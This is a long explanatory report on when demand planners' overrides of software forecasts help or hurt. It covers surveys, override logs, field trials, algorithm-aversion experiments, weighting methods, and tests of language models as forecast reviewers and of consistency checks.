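Planners mostly say they override forecasts because they know something relevant. For *Against your better judgment?* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 120 forecasters, mainly in the US, and 87% named at least one kind of event as an important reason for using judgment. Promotions and advertising were the most common at 51%, followed by price changes at about 46% and holidays at 36%. Only 10% named strikes. A company knows about its own promotions and holidays in advance and can often build them into the software, which would leave planners to adjust for the rarer events.

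The researchers also saw less respectable motives for overrides in the companies they visited. Many overrides were tiny, as if forecasters wanted to leave a "calling card" to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then get tired and accept the rest with little scrutiny. A company could check its own records for this pattern, since a product's place on the agenda is unrelated to how wrong its forecast is.

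Planners also react to noise. A planner might attribute a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, and the lack of a jump before last year's rise to high interest rates. A theory that can explain either result doesn't help the planner decide which to forecast. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), Fildes and Goodwin later listed a large error in the previous forecast as another trigger for overrides, though there is nothing to correct if that error was random.

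Some overrides reflect what people want from a forecast. In the 2007 survey, 63% of respondents said they adjusted for the relative costs of forecasting too high and too low, as the British retailer did. Senior managers changed the forecasts of 57% of respondents, and in 29% of cases they didn't consult the forecaster. The survey doesn't establish why, but a senior manager with useful information would have little reason to withhold it from the forecaster.

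Among respondents who had reviewed the effects of overrides, 69% thought overrides improved accuracy by more than five percentage points, and only 4% thought they reduced it. At the three manufacturers, the measured improvement in median error was 2.6 points for upward overrides and 5 points for downward ones. Nearly half of the respondents had never checked the effects. The respondents were mostly people who attend forecasting conferences, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

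### Thirty million grocery forecasts

The British companies used simple statistical software in the early 2000s. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied a large European retailer that got its forecasts from a leading AI supplier. The dataset contained 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day, along with data on products, weather and holidays.

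Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of the changes improved them, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers worked. As in the sunscreen example, a 50% success rate isn't enough to determine the average effect, but Khosrowabadi and colleagues also judged the quality of the changes and concluded that planners added no accuracy on average. Five per cent of the 30 million forecasts is 1.5 million overrides, which would have taken more than 4,000 hours even at ten seconds each, unless planners changed many at once.

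Khosrowabadi and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to find out what drew planners to intervene, and then a single decision tree to see how the factors worked together. Price, freshness and discounts mattered most. Planners paid more attention to expensive products, which makes sense under the review rule because mistakes on those products cost more. The extra attention would help only if planners could tell when a forecast for those products was wrong.

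Planners tended to adjust for weather and discounts that the software had already included. Suppose a discount usually doubles sales of a yoghurt from 40 to 80. The software forecasts 80, but a planner who doesn't know that this includes the discount doubles it again to 160. Increases of this size were more common than large decreases and were often inaccurate. Large decreases were generally more accurate. The British companies showed the same pattern.

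When planners had information that the software lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that an override would help rose above 70%. The value of an override therefore depends on what the software already includes, so planners need a list of its inputs before they change a forecast. For bread sold outside a football ground, the list might include the weather, the day of the week and the price, but not whether there is a match.

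### Pooled records and newer methods

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, though this varied somewhat between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, especially when large. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative signs instead.

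*Light-touch forecasting* (Van der Staak, Basten and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same year, is more favourable to planners. It examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and at judging the size of a decrease, but bad at judging the size of an increase. The finding on direction conflicts with the British records, in which a third or more of upward overrides went the wrong way. Both sources support giving less weight to a planner's prediction of higher sales when it includes a specific figure.

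Van der Staak and colleagues used this pattern to design a method that requires much less work from planners. It performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%. This is useful for organisations that are short of reviewers.

### Selection, missing sales and money

Planners choose which forecasts to change, so the changed and unchanged ones differ from the start, and comparing only their final errors can make helpful overrides look harmful. At the British manufacturers, overrides reduced the median error of the changed forecasts from over 20% to 15.7–17.6%, which was still higher than the 13.6% for forecasts that planners left alone.

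Forecast value added avoids this mistake because it compares each forecast with its own earlier version, but it covers only the cases that planners chose. If they pick the forecasts they know most about, their record is weak evidence of how they would do with the rest, and a manager who orders them to review twice as many may get much poorer results. Comparisons between planners can also mislead, because a company may give its hardest products to its best planner, who will then look worse than a colleague with easy ones. *Phorecaster365* therefore recommends reporting results by reason, difficulty, horizon and method of selection instead of ranking reviewers.

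Sales records don't show unmet demand, so they can make downward overrides look more accurate than they were. If a planner cuts a forecast of 100 sandwiches to 60 and the shop sells all 60, the override looks perfect even if 100 customers wanted one. When an upward override is too high, the unsold sandwiches make the error visible. This difference could explain part of the advantage of downward overrides, particularly for fresh food, which a shop can't keep in reserve. A company should mark the days when a product sold out and score those days separately.

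Improving accuracy doesn't necessarily raise profit either. Doherty (2024) objects that forecast value added rewards smaller errors regardless of what they cost. Suppose a missed sale loses $9 and an unsold unit loses $1. The software forecasts 100, the planner enters 120, and 110 customers come. Both forecasts miss by ten, so the override adds no value by this measure, but stocking 120 units loses $10 while stocking 100 loses $90. Doherty would use the measure once, to curb planners' overconfidence, but not as a permanent target. A company can meet much of the objection by scoring forecasts on the dollar cost of their errors.

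Past records can only give an estimate of how much money an override gained or lost, because the shop placed one of the two possible orders and the records don't show what the other would have earned. A randomised trial can measure the difference. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a trial at a chain of spare-parts shops in which overrides raised profit by 4.92%.

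A planner can also have valuable information even if her overrides don't improve accuracy on average. Suppose 90 of her 100 overrides each add ten units of error, and the other ten each remove 90. Her average effect on error is zero. Banning overrides would save the hours she spends on the 90 but lose the ten useful ones, which might be the company's only warnings of a factory closure or a product recall. Managers can separate the two groups only if she recorded her reason for each override.

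### Keeping a log that can be scored

Few companies have useful notes on why planners overrode forecasts. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they recorded reasons for overrides, but at the companies they visited, the researchers found unintelligible shorthand and no searchable categories of reasons. Three of the four British companies had software with a space for notes, but the notes didn't help forecasters explain past overrides when Fildes and colleagues asked about them. The researchers suggest having planners choose a reason from a standard list, which takes seconds and lets a company score all "promotion" overrides together.

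Writing down a reason may also prevent bad overrides. *Against your better judgment?* cites earlier work by Goodwin in which a written justification cut needless and damaging overrides from 85% to 35%, and median error from 10.0% to 3.6%. But in the paper's own survey, companies that recorded reasons reported hardly any more improvement than those that didn't. The most likely explanation is that nobody read the reasons afterwards.

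The log should include the naive forecast, the software's forecast, the planner's version and the figure the company finally used, since senior managers may change the number again. It should also include the date of each change and whether the product sold out. Once enough outcomes are known, the company can calculate the value added by overrides for each combination of direction, size and reason. A thousand overrides for the same heatwave or promotion may amount to only one test, because they share a cause.

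Some kinds of override will fail without being useless. A planner who always expects too much from promotions may still be right that sales will rise. Fildes and colleagues therefore fitted a correction to past overrides:

corrected forecast = a × software's forecast + b × planner's change

For the manufacturers' upward overrides, a was 0.987 and b was 0.450, so the planners' increases should have been less than half as large. If the software forecasts 1,000 and the planner enters 1,400, the corrected forecast is 0.987 × 1,000 + 0.450 × 400, or 1,167. For downward overrides, b was 0.989, and the planners' figures needed almost no correction. In a test on later data, formulas of this kind reduced the mean error of the retailer's upward overrides from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly better than the software's 30.3%. They reduced the mean error of the manufacturers' upward overrides from 42.5% to 32.9%,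 about the same as the software's. A correction for bias also improved forecasts in the six-dataset analysis.

Planners who know that a program will automatically halve their increases may stop taking care over them, or double them in advance. The correction would then be wrong because it is based on their old habits. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a related method in which the software learns how much weight to give planners' judgments. The method was more accurate than ordinary overrides and other established methods in a laboratory experiment and a field study, although van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, notes that in the field it was more accurate in most cases but not all.

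Changes to the model need the same scrutiny as changes to an individual forecast. Taylor and Letham's scheme at Facebook relies on analysts to change the model, and one good change can improve many forecasts. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied planners at a UK retailer who could add special events to the forecasting model. They could identify important events, but did so inconsistently and added too many. The log should therefore record who added an event, when, and which forecasts it affected, so that the company can rerun the model without it.

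Language models have begun to override forecasts too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a baseline forecast through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. Its stated reasons will probably be tidier than a planner's, but organisations can only tell whether its changes help by checking the outcomes.

A company with a scored log can restrict the kinds of override that fail. It might require approval before anyone more than doubles a forecast, or stop planners from changing one because of a discount that the software already includes. A ban on all upward overrides would be too broad, since the software's data leaves out some promotions. Where the company forbids a kind of override, planners should still be able to record the number they would have used, without changing the order. Otherwise the company can't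 tell if the software has got worse or the planners have got better.

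## Experiments on trusting, overriding and learning from people

Override logs cover only the forecasts that planners chose to change. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who may change a forecast, or what people learn about the software before they use it. The best-known experiments paid students and online workers small prizes for accuracy and examined when people will use software's forecasts. More recent experiments inside retailers measured how overrides affected errors and profit.

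### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In three studies, participants played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, using test scores, essay ratings and other application details. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. The model used the same data as the participants.

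Most participants began with a practice round of 10 or 15 forecasts. In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to see how the model did, how the human did, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus in the paid round. The human was usually the participant, but in one study was a stranger from an earlier session.

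Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, including most of those who had watched it beat the human. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and betting on the human, calculated from the published test statistics, was 0.38 in the first student study and 0.23 in the one with a stranger, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model had its biggest advantage. That may reassure an organisation whose software forecasts far better than its staff, though the airline studies also differed in using online workers.

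Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among people who had skipped the practice round and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in the human barely changed after people saw the human's larger errors.

Anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts had good reason to lose some confidence in the model, but people were wrong to judge it against perfection instead of against their own forecasts. In the first study, betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on oneself.

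### A small power to adjust

A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts a little. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and learned beforehand that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use their own forecasts or the model's, and the researchers randomly assigned what changes they could make if they chose the model.

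| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move each forecast by up to two percentiles as when they could move it by up to ten. Those with the two-percentile limit moved forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People who could make changes did better than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, participants completed one round, learned how they had done, and chose a method for the next. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to use it again, and limiting their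 adjustments led to better forecasts in the second round.

A company whose planners ignore its software could copy this cheaply by letting them move each forecast by, say, 2%. But that limit would block the overrides that matter most. A planner who hears that a rival shop will be closed may need to raise a forecast by half, and in the British records larger overrides were more often in the right direction. She would need another way to make a large change, perhaps by giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Fully automated ordering doesn't need small adjustments to get forecasts used. At Amazon, the system uses the forecast whether or not a manager likes it.

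### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them some advice, and let them revise. They measured reliance as

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a planner expects sales of 600, reads a forecast of 700 and moves to 630, the planner has given the forecast a weight of 30%. People usually give advice a weight of 30–35%, but when the advice comes from one other randomly chosen person, they would generally do best to give it 50%, by averaging the two estimates.

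In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some read that it was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true. Participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

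The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments tested different conditions. Logg and colleagues mostly compared software with other people, and participants hadn't seen either make a mistake, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared software with the participant's own judgment and let people see its errors. The results agree where the conditions overlap. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance, and they were more willing to bet on it over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for algorithms when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

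Planners are in the position most likely to produce aversion to algorithms, because they have to choose between the software's forecasts and their own judgment, and they see its errors every week. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this aversion. In the last of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

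However, participants in these experiments had little or no information that the model lacked, so rejecting its forecasts was almost always a mistake. A planner who knows about a football match or a product launch that the model didn't take into account may be right to reject a forecast.

### The effect of calling a system AI

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people treat a forecast differently when it comes from a system called AI. It reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one.

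People lowered the system's forecasts after earlier ones had been too high and raised them after earlier ones had been too low. They did this whether the system was called AI or a traditional model, but poor performance led to larger overrides when it was called AI, even when the two performed identically. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and are therefore more disappointed by its errors.

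Reacting strongly to a forecast error does harm if the error came from a one-off event, such as a coach party stopping at a shop for lunch. A tracking signal would help a planner tell such an event from a lasting change in demand.

The laboratory experiments are better evidence about the label's effect because they could hold forecast quality constant. At the retailer, the new system may also have brought new screens, training and instructions. But the field data cover a longer period than the earlier studies, and planners made smaller changes to the software's forecasts as it improved. The loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found after a short practice round may therefore fade among people who work with a system for months.

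If disappointment drives the larger overrides, a company could reduce them by telling planners before launch how large the errors are likely to be, for example by giving an 80% range with each forecast.

### Field experiments on the right to override

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a trial that directly tested whether a retailer should let its staff override forecasts. Experiments that pay students for accuracy can't show this. The trial covered 17,476 products at a chain of spare-parts shops. For some products, an inventory algorithm used the software's forecast unchanged, and for others, the company's 24 merchants could change the forecast first. The trial found that overrides increased profit by 4.92%.

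Nearly all the gain came from a small part of the catalogue. The next table ranks products by gross margin, calculated as the previous year's unit sales times the margin per unit.

| Products, by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Share of the profit gain from overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 62% | 66% |
| Next 10% | 21% | 31% |
| Next 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Remaining 70% | 9% | −7% |

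The negative figure means overrides on the remaining 70% of products lost money overall. If the company had allowed overrides only for the top 30%, it would have gained about 7% more from them, and its merchants would have had about 12,000 fewer products to consider. These figures come from the same data that suggested the cut-off, so the gain in another year would probably be smaller. They still support the review rule's emphasis on the stakes of each forecast.

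Merchants' overrides also cut the average squared error of forecasts by about 61% for products in the growth stage, whose sales are rising, though there were only 521 of these products. Overrides hardly changed the squared error for established products.

An earlier trial by two of the same researchers had the opposite overall result. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts cut profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on growth-stage products but lowered them on mature and declining ones. When broken down by product stage, the two trials' results differ only for mature and declining products.

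The results may differ because the merchants could change different things. In the later trial they changed a forecast, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold, whereas in the earlier one they overrode the decision tool itself. A merchant who knows that demand for a part is rising may still be bad at deciding how many to keep in each shop. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomising both kinds of override at one company, and differences in software or staff could also explain the results.

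Trials of this kind can overstate the benefit of overrides if parts share limited space. When merchants stock more of one part, they may leave less room for another part whose forecast they were not allowed to change. The second part then earns less, which makes automation look worse than it is. Companies could avoid this by assigning whole warehouses to one policy or the other, but few have enough warehouses for a precise result.

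### How much intervention, and for which products

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, varied how much people could intervene. A multinational maker of consumer goods forecast the demand for 1,888 products from a large Chinese online retailer, using a six-step process. The researchers assigned products at random to three groups, with a limit on the size of the last to keep the workload manageable:

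- In the first group, the software worked alone on 873 products.
- In the second, people could intervene in the two main steps for 746 products. One step divided demand among regions and distribution centres, and the other balanced the maker's own forecast against the retailer's.
- In the third, people could intervene in all six steps for 269 products.

Fifteen forecasters, each with more than four years' experience, did the work. They could consult colleagues about promotions, displays and production plans. The table gives the estimated errors, adjusted for differences between products. For the two-week forecasts, an error of 0.50 means the forecast missed by half of actual demand.

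| Products and horizon | Software alone | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |

In forecasts two weeks ahead, giving people a limited role reduced errors on established products by more than a third, but giving them a larger role eliminated that improvement. For products launched within the previous six months, full human intervention more than doubled the error. Revilla and colleagues think people see patterns that aren't there in short, noisy sales histories.

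They also conclude that people help most with long-range forecasts of established products, where the error fell from 1.59 to 0.78. That result is less secure because they define the 13-week measure unclearly, partly as a ratio of forecast to actual demand. If it is one, a perfect score would be 1, so 0.78 would mean that forecasts were too low, and the software's 1.05 for new products would be excellent.

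The results are also narrower than the 1,888 products suggest, because the analysis uses only the last week of the 50-week trial. That week was in April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted shopping. Errors in a single week share many causes, so a repeat in an ordinary month could produce quite different results.

The finding on new products seems to contradict the spare-parts trials, in which people helped with growing ones, but two differences between the studies may explain this. First, a growing product isn't necessarily new. A merchant who sells brake parts may know that a popular car is reaching the age when its brakes wear out, whereas nobody has much experience of a shampoo launched last month. Second, the studies used different measures. Revilla and colleagues didn't measure profit, and percentage errors become huge when a new product sells almost nothing, even if the mistake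 costs very little.

### Why accuracy and profit can disagree

Many studies of overrides found no average improvement in accuracy, yet the spare-parts trial found a gain in profit. One possible reason is that errors cost more for some parts than for others. Suppose each unit of error costs $80 for alternators and $1 for wiper clips, and merchants' overrides reduce the alternator error from 10 units to 8 but raise the clip error from 10 to 12. The average error is still 10, but the company saves $160 on alternators and loses only $2 on clips.

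The established products in the trial showed a very similar pattern. Overrides lowered the squared error by 0.55 for products with high margins and raised it by 0.53 for those with low margins. These changes almost cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed. Profit rose on the high-margin products and showed no clear change on the others. Neither change in error was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between them was.

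Merchants can also trade accuracy for profit by padding their forecasts where a shortage costs more than a surplus. These merchants showed little sign of doing so, because their increases and decreases nearly balanced, with an average change of 0.32 units. They could still have padded the forecasts for some products and trimmed those for others.

Private information is another explanation, and *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* offers a way to test it. Leaving aside any constant bias, overrides change the variance of the forecast errors by

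V − 2C

V is the variance of the merchants' changes across products. C is the covariance between those changes and the corrections the forecasts needed. It is large when merchants raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. If merchants changed forecasts at random, C would be zero and their overrides would only add noise. In the trial, V was about 2,361 and C about 2,065, so the variance of the errors fell by roughly 1,770.

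Dividing C by V gives 0.87, so on average about 87 of every 100 units by which merchants changed a forecast were justified. Overrides reduce the variance whenever this figure is above 50. In the correction that Fildes and colleagues fitted to the British manufacturers' upward overrides, the equivalent figure was 45, which is consistent with those overrides worsening the mean error. The manufacturers' planners may also have had useful information, but they overreacted to it.

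The spare-parts merchants' changes were therefore informative, at least for the products with large sales, which dominate this calculation. The merchants may have had private information, or they may have noticed a pattern in the sales history that the software should have detected.

A third explanation, that people choose well which forecasts to change, doesn't appear to hold for the merchants. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. Their changes were somewhat larger for high-margin products, averaging 17% against 13%. The company would have done better to choose for them which forecasts to change.

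However, accuracy doesn't explain all of the profit. Merchants added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although the improvement in squared error was small and statistically uncertain for both. A company that judged overrides by squared error alone would have missed this gain.

Algorithms set most prices at the fashion retailer Zalando, but managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on these overrides. They found that overrides could reduce profits, especially when the researchers had predicted they would do badly. Since the predictions came before the results, a company could screen overrides in the same way, letting most through and asking managers to reconsider the ones that resemble past failures.

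### Letting the software learn from people

In the field experiments, the planner's forecast replaced the software's. A program can instead treat her forecast as evidence and learn how much weight to give it. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* compares its version of this approach, which it calls human-guided learning, with four established ways of using a planner's judgment.

| Method | How it uses the planner's judgment |
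|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | The planner changes the software's forecast, and the company uses the result |
| Quantitative correction | A formula removes the planner's usual bias from her estimate |
| Forecast combination | The company combines her estimate with the software's forecast |
| Judgment as a model input | Her estimate enters the model as another variable, like price or weather |
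| Human-guided learning | A program repeatedly adjusts the weights on her judgment and the model's predictions, and uses her judgment to train the model |

The weighting is linear, which means that the combined forecast lies between the two numbers:

combined forecast = w × planner's estimate + (1 − w) × model's forecast

Suppose the model forecasts sales of 1,000, the planner expects 1,400, and w, the weight on the planner's forecast, is 0.25. The combined forecast is 1,100. If the company then sells 1,200, a weight of 0.5 would have given the correct forecast, so a simple learning program would raise w a little. It should not raise w all the way to 0.5, because one outcome is mostly luck. If the planner's estimates keep turning out too high, w will fall and her optimism will distort the combined forecast less.

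Human-guided learning beat these four methods in its laboratory and field tests. It performed about as well as another method, integrative judgment learning, and better under some conditions. The value of a planner's judgment thus depends on how the company uses it. Even if ordinary overrides lose money in a trial, the same planners' knowledge could improve the forecasts if a program weighted it properly.

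The program learns most when the planner's estimate is independent of the software's. In the maths-test experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before giving their own differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who had not seen it. Seeing the forecast also prevented very large errors. But a planner who starts from the software's figure of 1,000 and enters 1,050 reveals little about what she would have expected without it. A company could get an independent estimate and still prevent large errors by recording her estimate first and then showing her the forecast, as Logg and colleagues did with advice. This takes more of her time, so it makes sense mainly for high-margin products or for a random sample of the rest.

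Setting the weights also requires enough outcomes. A planner who forecasts bread sales every day supplies hundreds of comparisons a year, but one who estimates the effects of four promotions a year supplies only four, so the program should pool her record with those of similar planners.

### Explanations and stated accuracy

Software can also explain its forecasts, with the aim of encouraging justified reliance. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested this in a field experiment at a large fashion company. Product allocators received recommendations either from an interpretable model, whose workings they could see, or from an opaque machine-learning model.

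The allocators accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the interpretable one. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* gives two reasons. When allocators could inspect the interpretable model's workings, they tried to troubleshoot it and sometimes overruled it as a result. They were also more willing to accept the opaque model because they knew colleagues had helped develop and test it.

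Higher acceptance is good only if the recommendations are good. An allocator who can inspect a model may find that it has ignored a holiday and rightly overrule it, which she could not have found with an opaque model. But she may also wrongly overrule a sound rule because it looks too simple. Staff gave a fairly good reason for accepting the opaque model, since a colleague's test on hundreds of past recommendations is better evidence of a model's reliability than an afternoon spent reading its formula.

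Explanations can also make people worse at catching errors. In laboratory experiments, people who could see how a simple model worked were less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. For example, a planner who reads the twelve factors behind a forecast that a shop will sell 4,000 umbrellas may check that each factor is plausible but overlook that the shop has never sold more than 700.

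Stating a model's accuracy is simpler, but people need something to compare it with. Participants in the maths-test experiment knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but not how far off their own would be. Only 32% of the laboratory participants who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them. A planner who reads that the software's forecasts are off by 20% has the same difficulty, unless the screen also shows the error of her own overrides and of a naive forecast.

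To find out whether explanations help, an organisation should measure their effect on good and bad forecasts separately. It could show explanations for a random half of its forecasts and, once the outcomes are known, compare how often planners changed badly wrong forecasts and nearly right ones, with and without explanations. If explanations halve both rates, they have made planners more likely to accept forecasts but no better at telling good ones from bad.

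## Tests of checks made before the outcome is known

A manufacturer that wants cheap space on container ships next year has to sign the contract now, before anyone can score its forecast of next year's exports. The people signing need to judge that forecast, but records of overrides and field trials show only how earlier forecasts turned out.

Partial evidence sometimes arrives before the outcome is known. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a September forecast of 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If 10,000 people catch flu in the first month, the forecast is almost certainly too low. Few questions have such an intermediate result, and somebody has to define each one. The same post suggests comparing software's forecasts with the average forecast of a human crowd, but software that copied the crowd's average would get a perfect score.

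Other checks can be made before the outcome is known. Reviewers can compare a forecast with its own history, with related forecasts, or with the answers of other runs and models, and they can examine the reasons behind it. Researchers have tested all of these checks, using either past events or errors they planted.

### Plausibility review

People who review demand forecasts often start by looking at a chart. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Amazon, tested whether language models could review forecasts this way for the company. They gave the model a plot with past values in black and the forecast in blue, and asked it to decide whether the forecast was reasonable and explain why in a sentence or two.

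The main test used 500 plots of artificial data. The researchers made each series by adding up to four simple curves, such as waves, steps and straight lines, and treated the last fifth as the forecast period. In 250 plots, the "forecast" was the true continuation of the series. The researchers spoiled the other 250 by moving the forecast up or down, changing its trend, stretching or compressing its cycles, or adding false spikes. They also discarded the mildest quarter of the spoiled forecasts so that the faults would be easy to see.

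They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of bad forecasts that get a flag):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect flagger has an F1 of 1. One that flags every forecast has perfect recall, but half its flags would be wrong on this test, so its F1 would be 0.67. Bhan and colleagues also calculated F1 for the sound forecasts, then averaged the two F1 scores, weighting each by the number of forecasts of that kind. With all four faults mixed, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88, and a human expert who labelled the same plots scored 0.97. The models were good at spotting wrong trends but struggled with stretched or compressed cycles, which the expert found easy.

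In another experiment, the prompt gave the dates of a past promotion and a coming one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best, with an F1 of 0.84. But every model did worst when the past promotion had raised sales and the forecast showed no rise for the coming one. This weakness is more worrying because a retailer that missed the fault could run out of stock during the promotion.

Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus generally scored below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Still, a newer model can do worse, so a company should rerun its own test before it upgrades the model behind a flagger.

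A test set in which half the forecasts are spoiled makes flags look more reliable than they would be in practice, because it contains relatively few sound forecasts to flag by mistake. Suppose a model catches 88% of bad forecasts and clears 88% of good ones, for an F1 of 0.88 on the balanced test. If only 1% of a retailer's forecasts are bad, the base-rate problem means that about 7% of the model's flags would be correct. If a human expert scored 97% on both counts, about a quarter of the expert's flags would be correct. The weighted-average F1 would hide these low shares. For the model, it would rise to 0.93 because good forecasts would carry 99% of the weight.

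The artificial test was also easy because its sound forecasts were exactly right and its spoiled ones badly wrong, whereas most real forecasts lie somewhere in between. Bhan and colleagues therefore tested the language models on 1,000 real forecasts, made by a forecasting model called Chronos for products in M5, a public set of retail sales data. Each plot showed 120 days of sales followed by a 28-day forecast with its 10th and 90th percentiles. At first the language models flagged nearly everything, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. The errors in the table are quantile losses, averaged over nine quantiles and divided by the product's sales.

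| Model | Share flagged | Median error, not flagged | Median error, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 0.266 | 0.462 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | 0.262 | 0.342 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 39% | 0.251 | 0.292 |

The forecasts each model flagged were less accurate than those it didn't flag. But with the same instructions, one model would flag about 20,000 of a retailer's million forecasts and another about 390,000. The retailer would have to choose a model partly by how many flags its staff could read.

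Larger errors also don't prove that a reviewer could have improved the flagged forecasts. A flagger that picked out products with erratic sales could produce the same table. Comparing each error with that of a benchmark forecast, as Facebook's scheme does, would have tested this.

Every model also passed some forecasts that turned out to be very poor, though a model given only past sales will inevitably miss some.

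### Logical consistency

Many event forecasts have no history to plot, but a reviewer can check whether they contradict one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a program that does this automatically. It takes a question, writes related ones and submits each to the forecaster separately.

Suppose the software gives a 50% chance that dockworkers will strike before 1 March and, in a separate run, a 60% chance that they won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If the software had to trade at its own probabilities, anyone could profit by selling it one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if there is a strike, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if there isn't. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

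Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market where prices move with each trade. If p is the stated chance that something happens and q the stated chance that it doesn't, the profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The strike example gives 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. Stated chances of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give about 0.06. The formula weights a ten-point gap more heavily near 0% or 100%, where it can be the difference between a one-in-nine risk and a one-in-a-hundred risk.

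The table illustrates four of the study's ten checks. Its last two columns give the correlation between violations and Brier scores across a range of forecasters, first on questions from forecasting platforms and then on questions written from news articles. A correlation near 1 means that the forecasters with the worst contradictions were also the least accurate.

| Check | What should hold | Platform questions | News questions |
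|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Strike" and "no strike" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A strike by 1 March is no more likely than a strike by 1 June | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | The chance of a strike, times the chance that a factory closes if there is one, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
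| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
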